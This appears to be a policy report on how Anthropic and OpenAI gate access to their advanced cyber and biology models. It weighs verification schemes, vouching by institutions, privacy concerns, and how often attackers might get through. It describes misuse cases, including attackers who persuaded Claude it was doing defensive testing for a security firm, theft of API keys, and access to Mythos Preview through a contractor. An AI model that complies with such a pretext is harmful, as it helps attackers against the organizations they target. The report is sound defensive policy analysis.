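Choosing defenders by hand is difficult because they are numerous and varied. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) mentions enterprises, security vendors, researchers, software maintainers and public institutions. No company knows all of them, so a handmade list will probably favor organizations the company has already heard of. Such a list can also be arbitrary, since two people with the same job and record could get different answers. OpenAI calls central decisions inappropriate because of this arbitrariness.

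OpenAI argues that broader access can be safe because risk comes from the user and the level of access as well as from the model. On this view, a company can reduce risk by learning more about its users instead of withholding the model from most of them. It should judge applicants by clear criteria and gradually automate the process, so that decisions depend on evidence rather than a manager's impression.

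OpenAI also thought defenders would gain little from waiting. It observed that attackers were already experimenting with AI and that people were getting stronger results from existing models by building better software around them and giving them more computing time. When it launched its program in February, OpenAI had argued that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be available from other providers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the April announcement as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

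This principle is more promising for the helpline volunteer than Anthropic's original one because she only has to meet the criteria, not protect software that 100 million people depend on.

But someone still has to write the criteria, and those criteria largely determine who gets access. A rule that requires a passport and a company registration is objective, yet it favors a registered spyware maker over an informal volunteer group. OpenAI also made an exception for GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, which it limited to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. The same announcement warned that access to such models might restrict zero data retention, under which the company stores no prompts or outputs. A newsroom that needs to protect a source might therefore pass every check and still be unable to use the model.

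Published criteria still let rejected applicants see what they lack, and let outsiders check whether the rules exclude a whole group of people. Neither is possible when a company chooses its partners privately.

### Access with help

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organizations that need it most, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organizations often hold sensitive data or run vital systems but have underinvested in security for years. Many got by because skilled attackers were scarce, but AI makes attacks cheaper, so that scarcity may soon stop protecting them.

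A hospital with access to a powerful model still needs people who can supervise it, connect it to old equipment and make sure that repairs don't interrupt care. Ee and Kraprayoon don't expect the market to meet this need. Security vendors have little reason to build products for a small and fragmented group of customers, and better-funded employers such as banks compete for the same specialists. Even if hospitals and utilities raised their pay, training enough people could take years.

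Ee and Kraprayoon warn that a head start in cybersecurity could be wasted, as China's was with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained poorly protected, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

One proposal is a government-backed program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would begin by deciding whom to help first. They could improve the tools of security and cloud companies that already serve many customers, or start with energy, water, transport and communications, where failures could have the most serious consequences.

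The program would then adapt general models into tools for particular workplaces. National laboratories could provide digital twins (simulated copies of the systems that control physical equipment) so engineers could test a tool without endangering a real water plant. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems. The program would also place engineers inside organizations that can't afford to hire their own, perhaps through a national service scheme.

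Cost is a further barrier. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in June that high usage fees and shifting access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the most advanced US models consistently. In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens once free credits ran out. At those prices, a code scan using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750, and an organization that changes its software often would need to repeat the scan.

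Both companies provide some help of this kind. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits in April and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. In August, it announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. OpenAI has a $10 million cybersecurity grant program, and its coding tools have reached more than 1,000 open-source projects, which get free security scans. But credits and scans are most useful to people who maintain software, and they don't provide a utility or a helpline with someone to act on the results.

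If open-weight models are about eight months behind and training specialists takes years, the proposed program can't finish before attackers catch up. It would be more useful as preparation for later jumps in capability, which Ee and Kraprayoon also intend. Small organizations may also not need the best models, since experts told Axios that defending against AI-driven attacks doesn't require them. If that is right, money for staff and routine repairs would help many organizations more than easier verification.

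The proposal also offers little to the smallest groups. Officials will put a water plant ahead of a reporter's phone if they rank defenders by consequences, and a cloud company ahead of a helpline if they rank them by reach. Some newsrooms would refuse government engineers anyway, because the engineers could see confidential material.

### Institutions or public bodies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the question of whether AI companies should have the power to decide who gets access. For decades, a security company's competitive advantage came largely from its talent, data and infrastructure. Now it also depends on access to models that a few AI companies control. According to Axios, organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The AI companies also have a commercial interest in selective access, which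 lets them make money from powerful models without releasing them to the public.

One way to limit this power is to have someone else set the criteria or vouch for applicants. The most detailed proposals concern biology.

#### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers specialist tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins. The proof a user must provide depends on the tool's risk and how the developer supplies the tool.

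| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2: low | Covers many forms of life, but nobody has tested its results in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3: medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
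| 4: high | Uses genomes of dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A user can qualify as legitimate with an institutional email address or another credible link to a relevant group. To show a reason for access, she would also need a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and would have to show that she belongs to the scientific community. A specific project requires evidence such as a grant document or confirmation from a colleague.

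The requirements are lighter for an API because the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can watch for unusual use and cut off access. Carter and Butchello argue that an API is also fairer, because scientists without powerful computers or programming skills can use a hosted tool but might not be able to use a free download.

Carter and Butchello recognize that tests of legitimacy tend to favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South, so they let applicants offer a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. One person they interviewed wanted a human to assess applications instead of relying on automated checks. Human review is expensive and conflicts with OpenAI's plan to automate approval. Many developers of biology tools couldn't afford the stricter checks, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared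 platforms that would run the checks for them.

#### Vouching by research institutions

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would give institutions a much larger part in the decision. They argue that nobody can reliably predict from a biological sequence whether it will be dangerous, so developers need to know whether they can trust the user. Universities, hospitals and companies already vet the researchers they employ, and a biological design has little practical effect until someone tests it in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution.

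Their proposal has three tiers, which are successive checks and not levels of access:

1. A researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, her role and her purpose. The company that hosts the model keeps a list of institutions it trusts and rejects anyone on government exclusion lists.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens. If a researcher who is developing an influenza vaccine generates something similar to a viral protein, a reviewer would let her continue. The same output from someone who said he was studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation.
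3. The company looks for suspicious patterns over time, such as repeated flags or work that doesn't match the stated purpose. A person must review the case before the company suspends anyone.

An independent researcher could ask an institution to sponsor her. The institution would vet her and her project and take responsibility for overseeing her work. If it repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tools, all its staff could lose access. Companies would also share their exclusion lists, so a banned user or institution couldn't simply move to a competitor.

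These penalties give institutions a reason to vet people carefully, but also to refuse anyone unusual. A university gains little from sponsoring an outsider and could put its own scientists' access at risk. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, so one cautious university could make an honest applicant look suspicious to the next. They leave appeals to whoever adopts the framework. They also acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, that an employee could misuse genuine access, and that the scheme fails for models anyone can download.

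Vouching would be harder to apply in cybersecurity, where a skilled bug hunter may need only a laptop and belong to no institution. Still, Anthropic already accepts a firm's full membership of FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, as a credential for Red Team Access. A press association or a network of helplines could vouch for reporters and volunteers. It would need staff to check them and would have to accept some of the blame for its mistakes.

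#### Public bodies

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have public or independent bodies administer access. They divide AI systems into three tiers, for learning, research and development, and frontier work. Developers can classify their own systems quickly, but without independent verification. Legal thresholds have more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer to have national AI safety institutes certify systems. An international standards body would publish each tier's criteria, required evidence and conditions of access.

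Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but it didn't offer to let that body decide who could use its models.

Governments can be arbitrary gatekeepers too. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that Anthropic had just released to the public with additional safeguards. Anthropic complied by shutting down both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government in effect chose which defenders mattered most by allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 agencies and companies that operate or defend critical infrastructure (Tauschek and Wong, 2026, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*).

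Security leaders headed by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, objected that other companies' models with similar capabilities faced no such controls. It wasn't sure whether the order was a misguided security measure or a punishment for Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous killing or domestic surveillance. Before the order, The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that the White House opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while preparing to expand its own access.

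Letting a public body decide would therefore reduce one conflict of interest but could introduce another. This matters especially to journalists and activists, who might be investigating the same government that approves their access. A standards body independent of both companies and governments could avoid some of this, but the one Toh and Jain suggest is still only a proposal.

### No identity check on general-purpose tools

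Some privacy and press-freedom groups oppose identity checks on AI chatbots altogether. They argue that once a company knows a user's legal name, it can connect that name to everything she asks. Hackers have also repeatedly broken into services that store identity documents. EFF says that activists, dissidents, undocumented people and survivors of abuse often avoid services that force them to identify themselves, so a check can exclude them even if the company would have approved them. It adds that only the biggest companies can afford to verify everyone, which puts smaller developers that respect privacy at a disadvantage.

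The groups think the stakes are rising as more people depend on chatbots. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, says chatbots may overtake search engines as the main way people find information online. Vogus and Bhatia (2026), in *Online Age Verification Law Could Kill Whistleblowing*, warn of greater risks to journalists, dissidents and whistleblowers. For instance, an employee deciding whether to report a crime might not want to ask a chatbot about it under her own name.

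All of them were writing about age checks. EFF was criticizing the GUARD Act, a US bill that would require chatbots to verify every user's age, and Vogus and Bhatia were criticizing a similar child-safety bill, the KIDS Act. EFF has also defended access to AI models on free-speech grounds, but it did so in opposing government export controls. In the 1990s, it helped establish in US courts that software code is a form of speech, and it now argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. But it accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may ultimately justify limited regulation.

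Critics of the June shutdown came closer to discussing restricted capabilities. Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing that users control themselves, objected that a government could switch off a frontier model for everyone overnight. Gizmodo described a fear that technology companies, under government pressure, might force people to prove their identity to use essential online tools. Like EFF, both were mainly concerned with government power. None of these critics applied this argument to a company that chooses to verify people who want restricted cyber or biology capabilities.

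Parts of the argument apply to such a company. A volunteer who sends Anthropic her passport and accepts data retention has given it her name along with whatever her clients' files contain. The point about exclusion applies less, because an age check covers every user, while a verified-access program covers only those who want more than the general model provides. The constitutional point applies least, because the First Amendment limits what the US government can do and leaves a private company free to choose its customers.

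Supporters of verification can also agree that some use should remain anonymous. Toh and Jain would allow it in their lowest tier, and Carter and Butchello would let everyone use low-risk biology tools through an API. They would disagree with the privacy groups about more dangerous capabilities, where anonymity brings back the dual-use dilemma.

As a company moves more everyday work behind verification, its program becomes more like the universal check that EFF opposes. Anthropic's general models already block most cyber work.

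### How Anthropic and OpenAI have converged

The two companies' positions are much closer now than they were in April, and Anthropic has changed its position more. By June, it was saying that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. That month it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some high-risk cyber and biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product in August, and since October it has included Mythos even in the CVP tier open to individuals.

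OpenAI still offers individuals a way to get access, but it has become stricter about its most permissive models. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May only as a limited preview and has since closed Daybreak Red to most individuals.

Both companies have thus arrived at a version of Manage Access. Axios had already noted in June that they were converging on selective access. One likely reason is that each company's original approach fell short. Anthropic couldn't protect enough defenders through a short list of partners, and OpenAI built models that it considered too dangerous to release with only an identity check.

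The companies have made less progress toward the other proposals. Some outside credentials count in an application, and the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier, but the companies still write the criteria and make most of the decisions. Grants and credits remain far smaller than the program Ee and Kraprayoon propose.

The remaining disputes concern fraud, inclusion, privacy and responsibility. OpenAI's principle depends on whether checks can stop attackers who have genuine documents or borrow someone else's, and Anthropic's head start is less useful if those attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. The case for extra help or outside vouching is stronger if honest small organizations fail the current checks, or pass them but can't use the access they get. Privacy groups expect identity records to leak or end up with governments, and they expect this prospect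 to deter journalists and their sources. If a university, press association or public agency vouches for someone who then causes harm, it is unclear how much responsibility it should share with the AI company that granted the access.

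## Whether verification keeps attackers out

An attacker can reach a verified tier by applying under a false identity, by stealing or buying an honest user's account, or by applying under their own name and then misusing the access. A passport check helps only against false identities. Protection against the other two depends on how well users guard their accounts and how closely the AI company monitors use after approval.

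| How the attacker gets in | Main controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | ID and selfie checks, company registers, proof of past work | The attacker has a genuine passport or a real company |
| Stolen or resold account | Phishing-resistant sign-in, short-lived keys, limits on which devices and networks can connect | The account's owner shares or sells access willingly |
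| Misuse by a genuine user | Monitoring, caps on users, withdrawal of access | The requests look like ordinary security work |

No one reported in any of the cases below that an attacker had tricked Anthropic or OpenAI into approving them for the CVP or Daybreak. Nearly all the attackers seem to have used ordinary accounts. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that the checks work, because a successful impostor would try to look like any other approved user, and Anthropic introduced its current tiers only in October. The closest thing to a breach came in April, when outsiders used some route other than an application to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

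### False identities

Banks have checked identities for much longer than AI companies have, and criminals now sell bank accounts that have already passed these checks. In November 2025, FinTech Global reported that researchers at Resistant AI, which sells fraud detection, had bought one to test whether such offers were real. The account worked, even though the documents that came with it were fake and the company they described wasn't in the business register.

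In one month, the researchers counted more than 150,000 offers in 55 Telegram channels, though these were advertisements rather than sales, and some were probably duplicates or scams. One successful purchase is enough to prove that a check can fail completely, but not to estimate how often that happens. A look-up in the business register would have prevented this failure. Anthropic could do the same look-up because it asks organizations for a registration number.

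Fraud against AI companies has mostly involved creating cheap accounts in bulk. *Free tokens for sale* (2026), by the login software company Okta, describes resellers that collect free trial credits through fake sign-ups and offer discounts of 70% to 90%. One reseller had 881 users and sold access to general Claude models such as Opus 4.8. At an AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Okta's technical post dates these attempts to a three-year period, while Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, dates them to a single month, so their rate is uncertain.

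Okta hadn't seen passkeys, which tie a login to a device, in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked. This suggests even a modest extra requirement can make mass fraud unprofitable. Such a requirement wouldn't stop someone who needs only one account and can spend weeks getting it.

At least one criminal operation has sought access to a restricted model and has experience getting around identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Russian-speaking operation attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. The same operation produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and hijacked identity checks that real people were completing. Anthropic doesn't report that the operation ever applied to the CVP.

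Attackers can also lie about their work rather than their identity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They tried to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

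Anthropic's account doesn't mention a verified tier. The group told its story to a model, which had no way to check it against a contract or by calling the firm. A CVP reviewer can ask for a redacted client report, which makes the same lie harder, though a government could still manage it. The case also shows that a determined group could do serious damage with an ordinary account, so keeping it out of a verified tier would not by itself have prevented the attack.

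### Stolen and resold accounts

An attacker can avoid identity checks by stealing access from an honest user who has already passed them. Okta's other 2026 study looked for API keys and session tokens in data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Criminals released the data for free on August 2. Session tokens keep a browser signed in, so someone who copies a valid one can often use the account without a password or a second sign-in step.

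The data contained 561 different Anthropic session tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. This was one small free sample, so it can't show what share of AI users have lost an account. An unexpired token may fail, because a provider can cancel it early or notice an unfamiliar device. Okta doesn't mention verified accounts.

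These findings matter for the security rules in both programs. A hardware security key protects sign-in, but malware on the helpline volunteer's laptop could copy her session afterward. Okta recommends sessions that work on only one device, but websites have barely begun to support them. Another remedy is to accept connections only from known networks, which OpenAI already requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

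Attackers have used stolen AI access for weeks at a time. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group spent about three weeks using one victim's API key to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, among them European political parties and media organizations. The CVP's requirement to replace keys every seven days would probably have ended the three-week case sooner. It would have hindered the activist less, because he or she had several keys.

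Anthropic says that a stolen key can be resold, provides computing power at someone else's expense, and makes the attack appear to come from the key's owner. With a verified customer's key, the thief would also face looser safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to a CVP customer. It says the misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case in which someone was copying a model's abilities. That doesn't settle the question, because Opus and Sonnet were the models on which the CVP loosened safeguards at the time.

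Victims often discover theft when they see the bill. Kirk describes a software architect who was charged $25,000 in April for usage he hadn't authorized, and an organization that lost nearly $1 million. A thief who wanted a verified account because its safeguards are looser might need only a few dozen answers, which would add very little to the bill.

By November, stolen or fraudulently obtained access was contributing to attacks on a national scale. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency linked the rise to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin gives no figures for how often attackers used open models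 or resellers, and nothing in his account suggests that the resellers had verified accounts to sell.

### Misuse by people with genuine access

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor whose access helped the others reach the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks after the launch.

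No identity check on applicants could have prevented this, because the contractor already had a legitimate connection to Anthropic. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too, which made a leak almost inevitable.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 5,000 people have access and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing it improperly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. For a single team of 25, the most that Anthropic allows in Specialized Access, it is about 2.5%. But 200 such teams would again include 5,000 people, and the chance would again be about 99%. The cap on team size therefore can't prevent leaks across a large program, though it leaves fewer suspects when one happens.

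Some attackers also have real qualifications, so requiring proof of skill might not exclude them. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic traced attacks on about fifty organizations to a group in China that included two computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another.

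This problem is harder in the biology cases. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of researchers who had used Claude to redesign toxins. Their work was part of state-supported programs and had mostly medical aims, but it could also have produced harmful compounds. Anthropic's filters let most of it through because they target known weapons that could have catastrophic effects. The company banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

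Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably identify intent in such work and that only trusted-user programs can safely offer the most advanced biology capabilities. But a check of these researchers' jobs would probably have confirmed that they were scientists. A reviewer could have turned them away only by distrusting their institution or government, which would also have excluded colleagues doing harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

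After approval, monitoring can catch work that departs from the approved purpose. It might detect the helpline's account being used to map a foreign ministry's network, but not someone at the helpline analyzing one more piece of spyware in order to reuse it.

### How many attackers a check would let in

Neither company has published error rates for its checks, so this example uses assumed ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 1% are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

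- Of the 1,000 attackers, it refuses 950 and admits 50.
- Of the 99,000 honest applicants, it admits 94,050 and refuses 4,950.
- Honest people therefore make up 4,950 of the 5,900 refusals, or 84%.

Among the 94,100 people it admits, about one in 1,900 is an attacker, compared with one in 100 among applicants. By that measure, the check works well. The results change considerably with the assumptions:

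| Assumptions | Attackers admitted | Honest applicants refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 4,950 | 84% |
| Only 0.1% of applicants are malicious | 5 | 4,995 | 98% |
| 10% of applicants are malicious | 500 | 4,500 | 32% |
| The check stops only half of attackers | 500 | 4,950 | 91% |
| Stricter check: stops 99% of attackers, refuses 20% of honest applicants | 10 | 19,800 | 95% |
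| Lighter check: stops 80% of attackers, refuses 1% of honest applicants | 200 | 990 | 55% |

The stricter check keeps out 40 more attackers than the original and turns away 14,850 more honest applicants, or about 371 for each extra attacker kept out. It is worthwhile only if the average attacker would do more than 371 times as much harm as the average honest user does good. That seems unlikely for help with an ordinary malware sample, but it may be true for a model that can take down a power grid.

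Rejected attackers can also apply again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who applied ten times would have a 40% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95^10). About 400 of the 1,000 attackers would then be approved, instead of 50. The company can prevent much of this by using ID documents and selfies to recognize when several applications come from the same person. Honest applicants gain less from reapplying, since someone who lacks a certificate usually still lacks it a month later.

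The example also leaves out account theft. If criminals stole one in 1,000 of the honest users' 94,050 accounts in a year, they would gain 94, almost twice as many as the impostors got by applying. A company in this position would reduce risk more by protecting approved accounts than by asking applicants for more documents.

### Whether open-weight models make verification pointless

An attacker who can't pass a check can download an open-weight model instead. If open-weight models stay about eight months behind the best models, they will match the April version of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026.

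The NCSC's finding lends this objection some support, because verified-access programs do nothing about attacks carried out with help from open models. Attackers were already getting such help in November, and the agency said the hacking tools gave them no capability beyond a typical attacker's. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

But the best models are also improving. On December 1, the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models can't yet do the same, restricting the strongest models still denies attackers a valuable capability for a while.

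#### Delay

The usefulness of the time before attackers get a comparable model depends on how fast defenders act. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw, its maker issues a patch at once, and the owners of vulnerable systems fix half of the remaining systems every *h* months. If attackers need *L* months to get a comparable model, the share of systems still exposed at that point is 2^(−*L*/*h*).

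With a lead of eight months and *h* of two months, about 6% of systems remain exposed. With *h* of eight months, half remain exposed. If a leak cut the lead to three months, the figures would be 35% and 77%. Delay therefore helps most with software that updates itself, such as a web browser. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Delay helps least with equipment that an organization is reluctant to switch off.

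Defenders seem to be using the time. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said on November 3 that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That could mean the head start was working, or that attackers didn't need the new flaws. The second explanation fits the agency's later finding that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

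#### Traceability

When attackers use a hosted model, the provider has a record of their requests. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company would have seen the requests. Pushing attackers off hosted models therefore makes it harder for defenders to detect them.

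Verification adds a name to that record. This should do more to deter a consultant or student with a career to lose than an intelligence officer whose government will protect them. Verification helps little when the account is stolen, because the name belongs to the victim. Kirk points out that stolen AI access makes an attack much harder to trace to its source.

#### Revocation

Banning an ordinary account achieves little if the attacker has thousands more. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had used to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. A verified account is harder to replace, since each new one requires another person or company that can pass the check. Bans should therefore work better in a verified tier, as long as the AI provider recognizes banned users who reapply.

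A company must also ban attackers quickly. Some of the ShinyHunters intrusions took only hours from first access to large-scale theft, so a ban ten days later would have protected future victims but not the first ones. The company also cannot take back an exploit that its model has already written.

### What companies would need to publish

The figures available today don't allow anyone outside the companies to calculate how often verification fails. In June 2026, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year to March. It chose cases with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so the number is neither a total nor a rate. To judge whether verified access keeps attackers out, outsiders would need at least these figures for each tier:

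- the number of applications, approvals and refusals, and how many refused applicants were later accepted
- the number of active verified users, and how many accounts the company confirmed as misused, with separate counts for false identities, stolen accounts and genuine users
- the rate of confirmed misuse among ordinary accounts, for comparison
- the typical time between the first misuse and the loss of access
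- the results of test applications by people hired to pose as attackers

Counting false identities and stolen accounts separately matters because better checks on applicants address the first problem, while better security after approval addresses the second.

A company can count only the impostors it catches, so it needs test applications to estimate how many get through. A check that let through 5% of impostors would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all of 60 independent test applications. A company would therefore need to reject roughly 60 test applications in a row to support a claim that it stops 95% of attackers, and about 300 to support a claim of 99%. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

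## Whether small organizations get in

Most small organizations can probably get basic access, but it may not cover the work they need it for. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish approval rates by size of organization, so outsiders have to judge from the rules. Three invented applicants, all honest and good at their jobs, show how much the results can vary: a two-person IT team at a rural US water utility, a freelance malware researcher outside the US, and a nonprofit that tests the security of human-rights groups.

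| Applicant | Likely result at Anthropic | Likely result at OpenAI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | Defense Access within days | Daybreak Blue if a government owns the utility; otherwise an ordinary application | Staff time |
| Freelance researcher | Defense Access if her location is supported, but no higher tier as an individual | Blue if her region is supported and she has a paid plan and a hardware key; no Red | Region and client work |
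| Nonprofit | Defense Access within days; weeks of waiting for Red Team Access, or a refusal | Can apply for Blue and for credits; Red uncertain | Certification and client work |

### The water utility

About 45,000 US water systems, roughly nine in ten, serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). Many of these small systems lack the money, staff and expertise for adequate security. Suppose the utility is one of them, and its two IT employees look after everything from the billing software to the computers that control the pumps.

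The utility fits Anthropic's Defense Access. The employee who applies must be an owner or administrator of the utility's account, and Anthropic asks them for the utility's business details, a photo ID and possibly a selfie. Two people who use Claude only through its app could also fairly easily meet the stricter sign-in rules that start on December 15.

OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. A town's water department should therefore qualify, but a water utility owned by a private company or a customer cooperative would have to apply in the ordinary way, even if it ran the same equipment.

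So the utility can probably get access. Its difficulties start when the model returns a list of suspected flaws. The two employees would have to confirm each one, find out whether the equipment's manufacturer offers a patch, and choose a safe time to install it, all on top of their existing jobs. Operators often can't take control systems offline, so known flaws can stay unpatched for years, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*.

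### The freelance researcher

The researcher could run into trouble before she applies, because she needs a phone number from a supported location to open a Claude account, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. For the identity check, Anthropic accepts physical government IDs from most countries but not digital IDs, photocopies or temporary paper documents. Someone whose ID card is being replaced might therefore have to delay applying.

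If she passes, she can get Defense Access without a certificate or an employer.

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it won't approve anyone in a region where Daybreak is unavailable, however skilled they are. Elsewhere, OpenAI checks that applicants have the required paid plan and hardware key before it checks their identity, so they must pay for both before they know whether they will be approved. Two hardware keys, the TrustKey T110 and T120, don't qualify.

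Her employment status creates another difficulty, because OpenAI's extra account security isn't available on accounts that an employer manages or whose email domain an organization has claimed. Someone who had held access since April described this problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Support suggested opening a personal account. The user did so and completed the identity check, run by an outside company called Persona, but OpenAI then refused access.

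The limit on client work is more lasting. To analyze malware for paying clients, she would need Anthropic's separate approval for a managed service, and Anthropic doesn't say whether someone with no company officer to sign off can apply. Until she has that approval, she can use the looser safeguards for research she publishes herself but not for the client work that provides her income.

#### Dependence on US policy

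The US order of June 2026 showed that an approved foreign user can lose access for reasons unrelated to her conduct. When the government told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Dragos and Cisco, two US companies that had tested the model early, kept theirs. Few applicants have better credentials than ENISA, so a foreign freelancer probably could not have kept her account by offering more evidence.

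Much of OpenAI's recent expansion abroad has gone through governments. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes similar work with NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. These agreements could protect many people, but they don't give an independent researcher a way to get access. If she studies spyware that her own government uses, she also couldn't rely on that government to share its access.

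### The nonprofit

Anthropic lets nonprofits verify as businesses, so a registered charity with three security testers, one of whom holds an offensive security certificate, should get Defense Access without much trouble.

But it exists only to protect other groups. Like the helpline, it may need approval for a managed service before it can help them, even with defensive work.

Simulated attacks also require Red Team Access. Unless the charity has one of the credentials that Anthropic accepts from established firms, it must use the route for smaller firms, which requires two certified testers. A charity with only one would fail even if its uncertified testers were more skilled. The required evidence of past work is also a problem. A commercial firm can black out a bank's name, but a report on a small exile group might identify the group even with its name removed.

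If a second tester gets certified, the charity still has to wait, though it would have Defense Access in the meantime. Getting Red Team Access first and then applying to run a managed service would take about three weeks in total, even if Anthropic met its targets. That is tolerable for a planned test but too slow for a group that expects an attack this week.

OpenAI treats nonprofits as a priority group for subsidized access, but it doesn't say whether a small charity counts as one of the business or enterprise organizations that can get Red.

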